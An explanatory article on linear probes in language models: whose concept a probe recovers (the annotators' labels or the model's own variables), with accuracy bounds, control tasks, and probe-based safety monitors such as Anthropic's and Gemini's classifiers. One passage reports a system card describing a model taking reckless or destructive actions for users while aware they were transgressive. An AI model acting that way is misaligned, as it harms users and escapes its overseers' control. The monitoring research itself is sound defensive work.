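# Whose concept a probe finds: annotators' judgments and a model's own variables

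## What a probe is and where its labels come from

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a neural network's internal activity, without changing the network. The concept can be grammatical (is this word a noun?), factual (is this statement true?) or evaluative (is this comment toxic?). Most probing now concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Much of the interest is practical, because a probe takes little compute to run and may catch behavior, such as deception, that is hard to spot in the model's text alone. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used a probe's scores to train a model to avoid toxic replies.

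A probe learns from labeled examples, and for concepts like harm or toxicity, the labels originally come from people. A probe that predicts those labels well has matched how particular people sorted particular texts. It may also have found a quantity that the model computes and acts on, but predicting the labels well does not show that it has.

### Activations and layers

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to every vector, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to that vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream and the numbers at any point along the way activations. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. *A Mechanistic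 Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studies GPT-2 medium, which is tiny by present standards. With 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, even this model produces nearly half a million activations for a twenty-token comment.

Fitting a simple classifier to each layer goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which found that the classes became easier to separate with every deeper layer. The paper attributes this to the last layer, which training had forced to separate them. Those probes predicted the same categories that the network had learned to output, so the question of whose categories they were did not arise. A toxicity probe on a language model, however, may predict categories that the model never learned to output.

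### Training a linear probe

To build a toxicity probe, a researcher runs some hundreds or thousands of texts through the model and records one activation vector h for each, from a chosen layer. Since a text has many tokens, this usually means taking the last token's vector or averaging over all of them. Each text also has a label y, 1 for toxic and 0 for not. The probe is the formula

p(y = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

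Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of their products entry by entry, and b is a single number that shifts the threshold. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z into a probability between 0 and 1, so z = 0 gives 0.5 and z = 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to reduce a loss, which is −log p for a text labeled 1 and −log(1 − p) for a text labeled 0, usually with a penalty on large weights. The trained w is the probe's direction. Moving the activations along it raises the score, while moving them at right angles to it leaves the score unchanged.

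In each training step, a text changes w by an amount proportional to (y − p)h. The people's judgment determines y. The change doesn't depend on how later layers use h, so the fit can settle on a direction that none of them uses. The same is true of difference-in-means, one of seven linear methods that Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) compared in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. It sets w, without using a loss, to the average activation of the items labeled true minus the average of those labeled false.

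The researcher then scores the probe on held-out items, which were not used to fit it. The score is either accuracy or AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that the probe rates a random positive item higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Wehner and Fritz's procedure is typical. They gave toxic online comments to Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, had it generate replies of up to 64 tokens, and averaged the activations over each reply at every layer. They rescaled the activations, fitted a separate probe for each layer on 500 replies, kept the layer with the best validation AUC (layer 20), and used 50 held-out replies to set the probe's cutoff. The labels came from a text classifier, itself trained on labeled text, and not directly from people. It scored each reply between 0 and 1, and scores of 0.5 or higher counted as toxic.

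### From votes to a training target

The question "why do people traffic drugs?" is an item in Aegis, a collection of language-model exchanges for building safety filters. *Aegis* (2024) describes a taxonomy of harms, a written safety policy and a team of 12 annotators. A repackaged copy of the data, *Aegis AI Content Safety Single label*, shows the individual votes beside one final label. Two annotators marked the drugs question Safe, and one marked it Controlled/Regulated Substances.

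| Stage | What remains of the item | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and categories | A fixed menu of answers | Any worry that the menu has no entry for |
| Votes | Safe, Safe, Controlled/Regulated Substances | The annotators' reasons, and how sure they were |
| Majority label | Safe | The dissent, and the kind of harm it named |
| Training target | 0 | The difference between this item and a unanimous one |
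| Training pair | (h, 0) | The wording, except for what h preserves of it |

The last two rows assume that the probe's builder maps Safe to 0 and every other category to 1. This mapping is also a choice, since one of the other categories is Needs Caution.

One of three annotators chose Needs Caution for a rambling exchange about how many batteries somebody would need. That vote looks like a slip, while the dissent on the drugs question looks like a defensible reading of the policy, but the majority rule gives both texts the label 0. Some items have no majority. A user's question about whether people can really change their gender drew one vote each for Needs Caution, Hate/Identity Hate and Safe, and its final label is Hate/Identity Hate. Software often breaks ties alphabetically, which would produce that result. The item counts as hateful with the same weight as one on which every annotator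 agreed.

The questions put to annotators shape the target as much as the voting does. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had raters judge conversations between people and a chatbot by answering Yes, No or Unsure on a long list of criteria. A single Yes made that rater's overall verdict unsafe. The criteria range from the promotion of brands and celebrities to content that could directly enable serious harm. A probe trained on the overall verdict has to find whatever these have in common, which may be little more than being on the same questionnaire.

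Aroyo and colleagues' dataset has safety ratings from 104 raters for each of 350 conversations, where most projects use three to five. Trust-and-safety experts also labeled every conversation. The expert label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of the conversations, and in nearly all of these the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe. Replacing one set of labels with the other would therefore change about a third of a probe's training targets, even though the activations would stay the same.

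Toxicity labels often start as the fraction of annotators who called a comment toxic. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, between 3 and 10 people rated most comments in the Civil Comments collection from Jigsaw, a Google unit, and 7 votes out of 10 can mean a 70% chance that a reader finds the comment toxic. The dataset card of *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* gives a cutoff of 0.5 for the yes-or-no version, so comments with five or ten votes out of ten are both labeled 1, and a comment with four is labeled 0. Using a single label also discards the kind of demographic data on crowdworkers that an earlier release, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, includes.

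It can be hard to find out whose judgments a probe was trained on. Lee and colleagues trained their probe on 561,808 comments from Jigsaw's toxic comment dataset. Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service, describes the Wikipedia competition data as about 160,000 comments, with labels based on ratings by 5,000 crowdworkers. Anyone tracing the probe's labels back to the people who made them would first have to explain why the two counts differ.

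### Two concepts and four possible findings

The annotators' concept is the rule, stated or not, that a particular group of labelers uses to sort items. The written policy is only part of that rule. For example, all three Aegis annotators applied the Harassment label to a message from someone who feels uncomfortable, wants to tell a man to "buzz off" and asks for help. Apparently, either the topic or the mildly rude phrase was enough for them to apply the label.

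A model's own variable is an internal quantity that the model computes from its input and uses to produce its output. For example, a number inside the model might rise when a request looks dangerous and make a refusal more likely. This variable need not match the annotators' judgments.

If a probe trained on Aegis labels agrees with the annotators on new requests, it may have found a variable that the model uses in its own judgments, such as the one that drives refusals. This is usually what people hope for when they say a model "represents harm".

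The probe may instead have found the model's representation of what people would say. A language model learns by predicting human writing, including moderators' verdicts and arguments about what counts as abuse, and representing whether people would call something harmful would help it do that. Such a representation is just as much inside the model. The model may even use it, for instance to predict a moderator's decision, without it affecting how the model itself treats the request.

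A third possibility is a combination that exists only in the probe. If the model separately tracks mentions of drugs, an angry tone and requests for instructions, some weighted sum of the three may match the annotators' labels closely, and training will find the weights even if the model never computes that sum. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes a common criticism that a probe may learn the feature itself instead of detecting it. The paper retrains its probes on randomized labels or activations to see whether the test score drops, and compresses the activations so that the probe has fewer weights. A drop under randomized labels shows that the real labels have a systematic relation to the activations, but the model could still never compute the sum.

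A probe's labels can differ from the variables a network uses, even for something as simple as the color of a disc. Researchers probed a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, first labeling each square black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly with these labels, while more complex probes succeeded. Linear probes worked once the labels became "current player's disc", "opponent's disc" and "empty". The network represented whose disc was on each square, and the complex probes had been computing the color from that.

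Finally, the probe may have picked up surface cues, which are features of wording or format that correlate with the label in one dataset. In collections of sentence pairs where the task is to spot contradictions, words like "not" and "never" appear with the contradiction label often enough that Mallen and colleagues used their presence as a rule for generating plausible wrong answers. Aegis may contain a similar cue. In its opening rows, all three items with several turns have a label other than Safe, while most single user messages are labeled Safe. Three items are too few to establish a pattern, but a probe that had only learned to recognize long, multi-turn texts would classify all three correctly.

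The possibilities can mix, and Lee and colleagues' probe shows how hard they are to separate. They describe the probe, which reached 94% accuracy, as "an aggregate of all the relevant signals" in the model. That could equally describe a sum the probe assembled or a variable of the model's own. The vocabulary items closest to the probe's direction are swear words. Subtracting the direction from the last layer lowered the average toxicity of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.245 on prompts chosen to provoke it, so the direction does affect what the model writes. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found the same pattern in four models. But the last layer comes just before the model chooses a word, so subtracting a vector that points toward swear words there will make them rarer, however the model interpreted the comment it read.

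### The direct translator and the human simulator

A version of this problem arises in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. In some sequences, the diamond is taken and the camera is tampered with so that it still shows the diamond in place. For the predictor to predict that image, its internal state must represent the tampering in some form. The AI's owners therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers by watching videos they can understand.

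Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator answers by translating the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. The human simulator answers by predicting what a person would conclude from the video. When the thief has doctored the camera, the translator answers "No" and the simulator answers "Yes". The two agree on easy videos, so the training data cannot favor the translator. Where the human labelers make mistakes, the data favors the simulator, which reproduces those mistakes.

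A probe trained on human labels is a simple reporter, and the human simulator corresponds to the second of the four findings. No general remedy is known. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports on a contest for training methods that would yield the translator. The contest received 197 proposals, and the report describes the main families, with counterexamples. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) still uses the distinction between the translator and the human simulator to motivate a method for training on flawed feedback.

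There is some encouraging evidence for facts. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. They trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the model's output matches the correct answer, and then tested them on Bob's. Probes in the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer when the model gave the wrong one. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. However, the models already had the relevant knowledge and learned the errors through light fine-tuning, which probably made the truth easier to find than in a model that had learned its errors from the start.

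### Why values are harder than facts

Mallen and colleagues knew which answers were correct because they could do the sums. In the vault example, someone could in principle open the door and check. The source of the labels matters even for factual questions. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that probe scores changed with the automatic method used to mark a model's answers right or wrong. Those marks can at least be checked against the facts, but no outside measurement settles whether a comment is toxic. When a probe's output differs from the annotators' labels, the probe may be wrong, the annotators may be wrong, or the probe may be detecting a different concept from the one the annotators applied.

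Christiano and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases. They consider only questions whose answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening, and they put "How good are the consequences of action A?" well outside that scope. One of their borderline cases closely resembles the problem with values. An AI knows that viruses cause flu, but the people questioning it believe in miasma, or bad air, and ask whether miasma was present at a party. The AI has no variable for miasma, and Christiano and colleagues consider how it should answer a philosophical problem.

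Lee and colleagues found many components in GPT-2 medium that aligned with their toxicity probe. One promotes words like "delusional" and "arrogant", another mostly obscenities, and another sexual terms. The crowdworkers' single word may therefore cover several things that the model represents separately. For a concept like toxicity, the human simulator may not be the wrong thing to find. A forum moderator needs it to predict what users will object to, though an engineer could not use it to learn why the model refused a request.

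## Why high accuracy does not show whose concept was found

An engineer who wants to learn why a model refused a request needs a probe that matches the model's own judgments, but usually has only the probe's score against annotators' labels. Simple counting shows that a high score is weak evidence that the probe also matches the model's judgments, even if the model mostly agrees with the annotators.

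### How far accuracy limits agreement with the model

Take a set of items with yes-or-no labels. The probe matches the annotators on a share p of the items, and the model's own judgment matches them on a share a. Let x be the share on which the probe and the model both differ from the annotators. With only two possible answers, both then give the same answer. They disagree only where exactly one of them differs from the annotators. The probe alone differs on (1 − p) − x of the items and the model alone on (1 − a) − x, so the share on which probe and model agree is

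1 − [(1 − p) − x] − [(1 − a) − x] = p + a − 1 + 2x

Knowing p and a leaves x open. It can be as small as 0 if p + a is at least 1, because the two sets of differences then have room to avoid each other. It is largest when the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger, which makes x the smaller of 1 − p and 1 − a. Therefore

p + a − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |p − a|

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) derived the same limits to compare the errors people and neural networks make when recognizing objects.

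Suppose there are 1,000 comments, with a = 0.90 and p = 0.92. The model and the annotators differ on 100 comments, the disputed items, and the probe makes 80 errors by the annotators' standard. With the same 92% accuracy, the probe could match the model on anywhere from 820 to 980 comments, depending on how many of its errors fall among the disputed items. If all 80 do, it gives the model's answer on 80 disputed items and the annotators' answer on the other 20, so it matches the model on 980 comments. If none do, it gives the annotators' answer on all 100 disputed items and matches the model on only 820 comments.

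Raising the accuracy does not help. The table keeps a at 0.90 and varies p.

| Probe's accuracy against annotators | Fewest comments on which it can match the model | Most |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 750 | 950 |
| 90% | 800 | 1,000 |
| 92% | 820 | 980 |
| 95% | 850 | 950 |
| 98% | 880 | 920 |
| 100% | 900 | 900 |

A probe that read the model's judgment perfectly would score 90%, because the model agrees with the annotators on 90% of items. Above that score, the probe's highest possible agreement with the model falls by one point for each point of accuracy gained. A probe that scores 100% gives the annotators' answer on every item where they and the model disagree.

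Comparing the probe with the model directly is better, but the raw percentage of agreement can mislead. If the 80 errors fell at random, about 8 would land on disputed items and the probe would match the model on 836 comments. Agreement of 84% would therefore be almost no evidence that the probe had found the model's concept. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives a starker example: two observers who are each 95% accurate and err independently still agree 90.5% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for complete agreement. In the comment example, it can lie anywhere from −0.10 to 0.88.

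AUC has the same weakness as accuracy. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) compares two scores, T and T + αN. T is 1 if the wanted concept is present and 0 otherwise, N is the same for a correlated attribute, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The second score is at least 1 when the concept is present and at most α when it is absent. Both scores therefore rank every item with the concept above every item without it and have an AUC of 1, even though the second score also changes with N.

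### Choosing layers and labels by accuracy

Researchers routinely use the score to decide which probe to keep. Wehner and Fritz kept the layer with the best validation AUC. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers of a model and keeps the earliest with the highest cross-validated AUC. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) goes further and treats a probe's accuracy at a layer as a measure of how well the network learned the concept there.

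Suppose the probe at layer 12 reads the model's judgment perfectly and scores 90%, because the model agrees with the annotators on 90% of items. The probe at layer 20 scores 92% and gives the annotators' answer on every item where the model and the annotators disagree. Researchers usually keep the probe with the higher accuracy, so they would choose layer 20. A larger validation set would only make them more certain of that choice, since the two-point difference is real. The same thing can happen when they choose the size of the weight penalty, the training method or how to average over tokens.

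Probe scores often differ little between layers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026), AUC for each model and concept varied by at most 0.04 across layers from three-eighths of the way up the network onward. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports a median probe accuracy of 0.999 at the end of a model's training, with most concepts at 0.99 or above, and concludes that accuracy cannot rank the layers. When scores are this close, a few disputed items can determine which layer is chosen.

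Accuracy is still sometimes a useful guide. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) tested speech models by steering them, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. For speakers' age in HuBERT, steering tended to help more at layers with more accurate probes (rank correlation 0.64). For speakers' gender in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004, and probe accuracy peaked at layer index 9 while the benefit of steering peaked at index 23.

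Choosing labels by probe accuracy carries the same risk, because worse labels can produce a more accurate probe. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step of a model's written reasoning and sorted the continuations by whether the model ignored the error, corrected it or followed it. The original labels came from a keyword rule that treated words like "wait" as a sign of correction. Probes predicted these labels with 99.9% accuracy, but the same probe design on the same activations reached 75.0% when a language model judged the continuations instead. The keyword rule had sometimes counted words in the researchers' inserted text as the model's correction, so its labels partly recorded which kind of error the researchers had inserted.

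Some probes match human judgments better than the model's own answers do, so p is greater than a. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) reports several such cases for human ratings of whether a document is relevant to a search query. One possible explanation, which the paper tests, is that the model represents something internally that its output doesn't express. Another is that the probe learned the raters' standard from its training labels. Either way, the bound rules out a perfect match between the probe and the judgment in the model's output.

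### When the annotators are unreliable

So far we have treated the labels as an exact record of the annotators' concept. If the annotators followed a rule but 5% of the final labels were random errors, a probe that followed the rule perfectly would score 95%. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, estimates its label accuracy at 97.1% and notes that a score much above this would mean agreeing with the labelers' errors.

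Slips also lower the model's measured agreement with the annotators. If a probe or model matches the rule on a share q of the items, and a share e of the labels are slips, it matches the labels on

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q

With e = 0.05, the probe's measured 92% corresponds to 96.7% agreement with the annotators' rule, and the model's 90% corresponds to 94.4%. These corrected figures narrow the probe's possible agreement with the model from 820–980 comments to 911–978.

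However, the disputed items become harder to interpret. On about 47 of the 100, the annotators would have slipped and the model would have followed their rule. A probe that had perfectly learned only that rule would still match the model on those 47. Without an estimate of the slip rate, this agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the probe partly reads the model's judgment.

This calculation assumes that the slips are random. If annotators consistently mark harmless questions about drugs as harmful, a probe can learn to do the same and score above a ceiling calculated from the written policy. Adding votes does not necessarily solve the problem, because a vote cannot cancel a mistake that most of the annotators share. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives each annotator separate rates of false positives and false negatives, and shows that a majority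 vote does not in general remove the resulting bias. Its result concerns calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

Raters can also genuinely disagree. If 70% of the people who might rate a comment would call it toxic, the best possible prediction of one randomly chosen rater's label is right 70% of the time, and the best prediction of the majority label of three raters is right 78% of the time. The ceiling on a probe's accuracy therefore depends on which of these labels it is scored against. The estimated ceiling also depends on the statistical method. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) found that, for emotion labels, estimates of the unavoidable share of a classifier's error ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.03. The only conclusion that held up under all the checks was that at least about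 a third of the error was unavoidable. A probe's 92% accuracy might therefore be close to the ceiling or well below it, and in either case the ceiling would not show whose judgment the probe follows on the disputed items.

### Probes built on the wrong features

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, deliberately built probes that should have failed. They used ResNet50, an image-recognition network, and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. For each kind, they trained a standard probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then ran it on more images without the object until they had 50 false positives, such as pictures with no horse that the horse probe had classified as containing one. Finally, they trained a second probe to separate these false positives, labeled as if they contained the object, from ordinary images without it, so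 none of the second probe's training images contained the object.

On held-out images, half of which contained the object, the standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the deliberately misaligned ones 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", objects that tend to occur in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

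Some of that overlap follows from the design, since the standard probe was used to select the second probe's training images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate test, which kept the objects in the test images and replaced the backgrounds with random ones. The standard probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, although the unnatural pictures may also have confused the network. A different kind of probe, trained to respond to the part of the image that the object occupies, fell only from 63% to 59%. Of the five types they compared, it had the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest accuracy on random backgrounds, so choosing by ordinary accuracy would have eliminated it. The standard probes had still learned something about the objects, since moving the activations along the "dog" direction raised the network's predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared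 with the 50% expected of an irrelevant direction.

Klein found a similar problem in two language models, using probes for whether a restaurant review praised the service. In 90% of the training reviews, opinions of the food and the service matched. Klein then tested the probes on reviews that people had edited to change only the opinion of the food. Among Qwen2.5-7B probes with statistically equivalent AUCs, this edit moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Training on reviews where the two opinions were unrelated removed most of the effect. A toxicity probe trained on real comments, where insults and swearing tend to occur together, is likely to have the same problem.

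The probe that Klein selected by AUC had an average shift of 69%. Selecting the probe by its performance on reviews where food and service differed reduced the shift to 54% and lowered AUC by only 0.012. These measurements concern which features of the text a score follows and, as Klein points out, do not show what the model computes with those features.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A more familiar worry is that the probe has memorized its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the standard test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Since the tags had no connection with grammar, a probe could learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its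 tag. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. It was slightly more accurate but much better at memorizing. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy could also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

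*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes this test because a control task gives a word like "love" the same tag everywhere, although it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Real grammar depends on context, so the control task differs from the real one in more than randomness. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity scores ranked a new probing method as the least selective, but the paper's other experiments ranked it as the most selective.

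Even a flawless control task would not show whose concept a probe had found. Suppose that linear probes at some layer reach 55% accuracy on random labels. A direction that matches the annotators on 92% of the comments then has a selectivity of 37 points, and one that reads the model's judgment perfectly, and matches the annotators on 90%, has a selectivity of 35. The control score depends on the activations and the type of probe, so it is the same for both directions, and subtracting it leaves the annotators' direction two points ahead, as before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but they can encode both concepts at once, because neither is random.

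A probe can also pass the test by reading surface cues. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained probes to tell positive from negative adjectives in Gemma 3 1B. They were perfectly accurate on the input embeddings, the vectors the model assigns to tokens before its first layer. Selectivity was also high, even though the probes were only reading the words. Leung then added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and neither word alone could give the answer. Accuracy fell to 50% on the embeddings and reached 100% by layer 8.

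Leung's second experiment worked because it targeted a particular rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also targets one, using control tasks. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when researchers insert them elsewhere. Early states succeed more often, so a probe might learn only a state's position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperform this control. When the rival explanation is the annotators' own concept, researchers can train the probe on items where the annotators and the model agree, then test it on items where they disagree.

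## Deciding which concept the probe is meant to find

Whether a probe should give the annotators' answer or the model's on disputed items depends on what the probe is for: enforcing a policy, reproducing people's judgments, auditing a model or training one.

### Monitors that enforce a written policy

A monitor checks a model's traffic and either blocks whatever breaks a rule or passes it on for closer inspection. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its research systems inspects activations at every token and sends anomalies to automated investigators. A probe in such a system should target the category that people defined in the rule, provided that the labels express it. If a policy forbids help with nerve agents, for example, a probe that tracked the model's own judgment where that judgment differed from the policy would be a worse monitor.

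Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has trained one such probe with labels that derive from a written list of principles. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* calls this list a "constitution". It permits recipes for mustard, for example, and forbids recipes for mustard gas. Claude helps turn the constitution into synthetic requests and answers of each kind listed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with data of this kind about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They replaced the yes-or-no labels with graded scores from a classifier they had fine-tuned from Sonnet 4, although the original labels worked about as well. People wrote the constitution, but a language model applied it to the individual cases, so any systematic errors it made would pass into the probe.

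Even a label that fits the policy can be wrong for part of an exchange. Each label covers the whole exchange, while the probe gives a score after every token so that it can stop a bad answer early. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful. Because their labels differ, an ordinary loss pushes the probe toward a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's raw score over 16 tokens and weighted the loss at position t in proportion to exp(z_t/τ), where z_t is the averaged score and τ is a constant set to 1. Positions with low scores then add little to the loss, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

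In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe of this type sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together would have refused 0.05%, so about one in 110 of the probe's alarms would have led to a refusal. A false alarm from the probe only uses some extra computation, so the probe can cover a wider category than the policy does.

The policy itself can change. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, the cybersecurity safeguards now let any user search source code for vulnerabilities but still block the same search in compiled programs, a technique more typical of attackers. Some exchanges that used to count as violations are now legitimate, however the model itself classifies them, and labels made under the old policy no longer match the new one. Anthropic built the training set from exchanges that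 violated its policy, variations that mimic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) and attacks by automated testers. To measure false alarms, it used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions.

Google DeepMind relied more on specialists. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, work that informed the probes now deployed in Gemini, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used short attack prompts that cybersecurity experts had chosen and labeled. The experts also chose and labeled "hard negatives", benign requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Even so, Kramár and colleagues suspect that labeling errors explain some of the poor results. They set the probe's cutoff by weighting the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic at 50, the rate of missed attacks at 5 and the false-alarm rate on hard negatives at 2.

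When a language model supplies the labels, people who apply the same definition can check them. *What are They Thinking?* did this for concepts such as ambition and envy. It defined each concept first, had people label at least 360 examples by that definition, and revised the labeling model's instructions until the model matched more than 90% of those labels. The model could still disagree with people on almost one example in ten.

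### Harmful requests and harmful-sounding words

Even with a clear policy and faithful labels, a probe may respond to alarming vocabulary. Tsatsos (2026) tested this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same words. "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but the same question about a person is not. The labels mark what a well-calibrated model should refuse, so the probe's target is again a norm that people wrote down.

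Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants, and tested the probes only on kinds of prompt left out of the training set. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters, reached 0.728, so the probes were clearly detecting more than vocabulary.

Their advantage shrank on prompts from a different source, OR-Bench, which contains prompts that sound harmful but that its moderation judged safe, and others that it judged toxic. The probes reached 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default cutoff, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds. Some of the errors may instead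 come from a difference in norms, since a probe that matched XSTest's standard perfectly could still classify some prompts differently from OR-Bench's moderation. In either case, a company that used one of these probes as its only filter would block about a third of benign requests that sound harmful.

Cutoffs did not carry over either. One that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

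A monitor also has to keep working when its model is replaced. Tsatsos applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat version of its base model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base on a stronger model's output. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

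Geometry explains part of this. If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two equal round clouds and the rotation θ were the only cause of loss, the probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation between them. That predicts 82% to 86% for the reasoning models, but the probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because some of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it cannot affect the score. False alarms were less stable, and on the reasoning models the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. The transfer is useful to someone enforcing XSTest's norm, but it does not show that any of the models applies that norm, since Tsatsos measured no refusals or other behavior.

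### When the annotators' view is the aim

Sometimes the purpose is to reproduce people's judgments. Political scientists may want a language model to label thousands of tweets as their annotators would, and any political leaning in the model is then a source of error. *Ideology as a Problem* (Xia, Tang and Li, 2026) studied this with MITweet, a collection of tweets that people labeled Left, Center or Right on twelve topics. Without examples or extra training, Qwen-2.5-7B matched 44.93% of the labels and Llama-3-8B matched 46.96%.

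Qwen leaned heavily toward Left, whatever the human label, but it cannot have answered Left every time. Its macro-F1 (the average of a per-class accuracy score) was 36.55%, and a model that always answered Left could reach at most 33%, because it would score zero on the other two classes.

Xia and colleagues left both models unchanged and corrected their output with two numbers computed from an activation vector h:

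s = v·h + c and g = softplus(u·h + d)

The softplus function keeps g positive. The correction then adjusts the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities:

- Left: subtract s + g/2
- Center: add μg
- Right: add μs − g/2

A positive s moves the answer from Left toward Right, while g moves it toward Center. Training determines v, u, c, d and the factor μ, which lies between 0 and 1. With 20% of the labeled examples for each topic, accuracy rose to 65.88% for Qwen and 66.83% for Llama, compared with 49.25% and 50.82% when the prompt described what Left, Center and Right mean.

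The result shows that the human category can be decoded from activations even when the model's answers do not follow it. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from decoding. The constant c shifts every tweet by the same amount, and if a model answers Left too often, a constant shift toward Right would help by itself. The baselines do not include a correction that uses only constants.

The experiments fit the dataset's labels and don't compare individual annotators, although the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "annotator-specific". They also don't show that either model has a left–right variable of its own. Training fitted v to the labels, and the weighted sum may exist only in the correction.

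### Audits of the model's own judgment

An auditor who wanted to know the model's politics could not use that correction, because it relies on MITweet's labels. The disputed items matter most in an audit of what a model values or judges. A probe that reproduced the annotators' labels perfectly would show no differences between the annotators and the model, and an auditor might mistake this for proof that the model shared the annotators' standard.

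The auditor also has to say which of the model's variables would answer the question. A model can represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions, for instance. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Analyses of its internals indicate that it is aware at the time that the actions are transgressive. "Aware" could mean that the model represents the fact that people would object, or that it treats the action as wrong by some standard of its own. To test the first claim, the auditor should look for a representation of people's judgment. The second requires evidence that the model has a standard apart from what it predicts people would say.

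### Training a model against a probe

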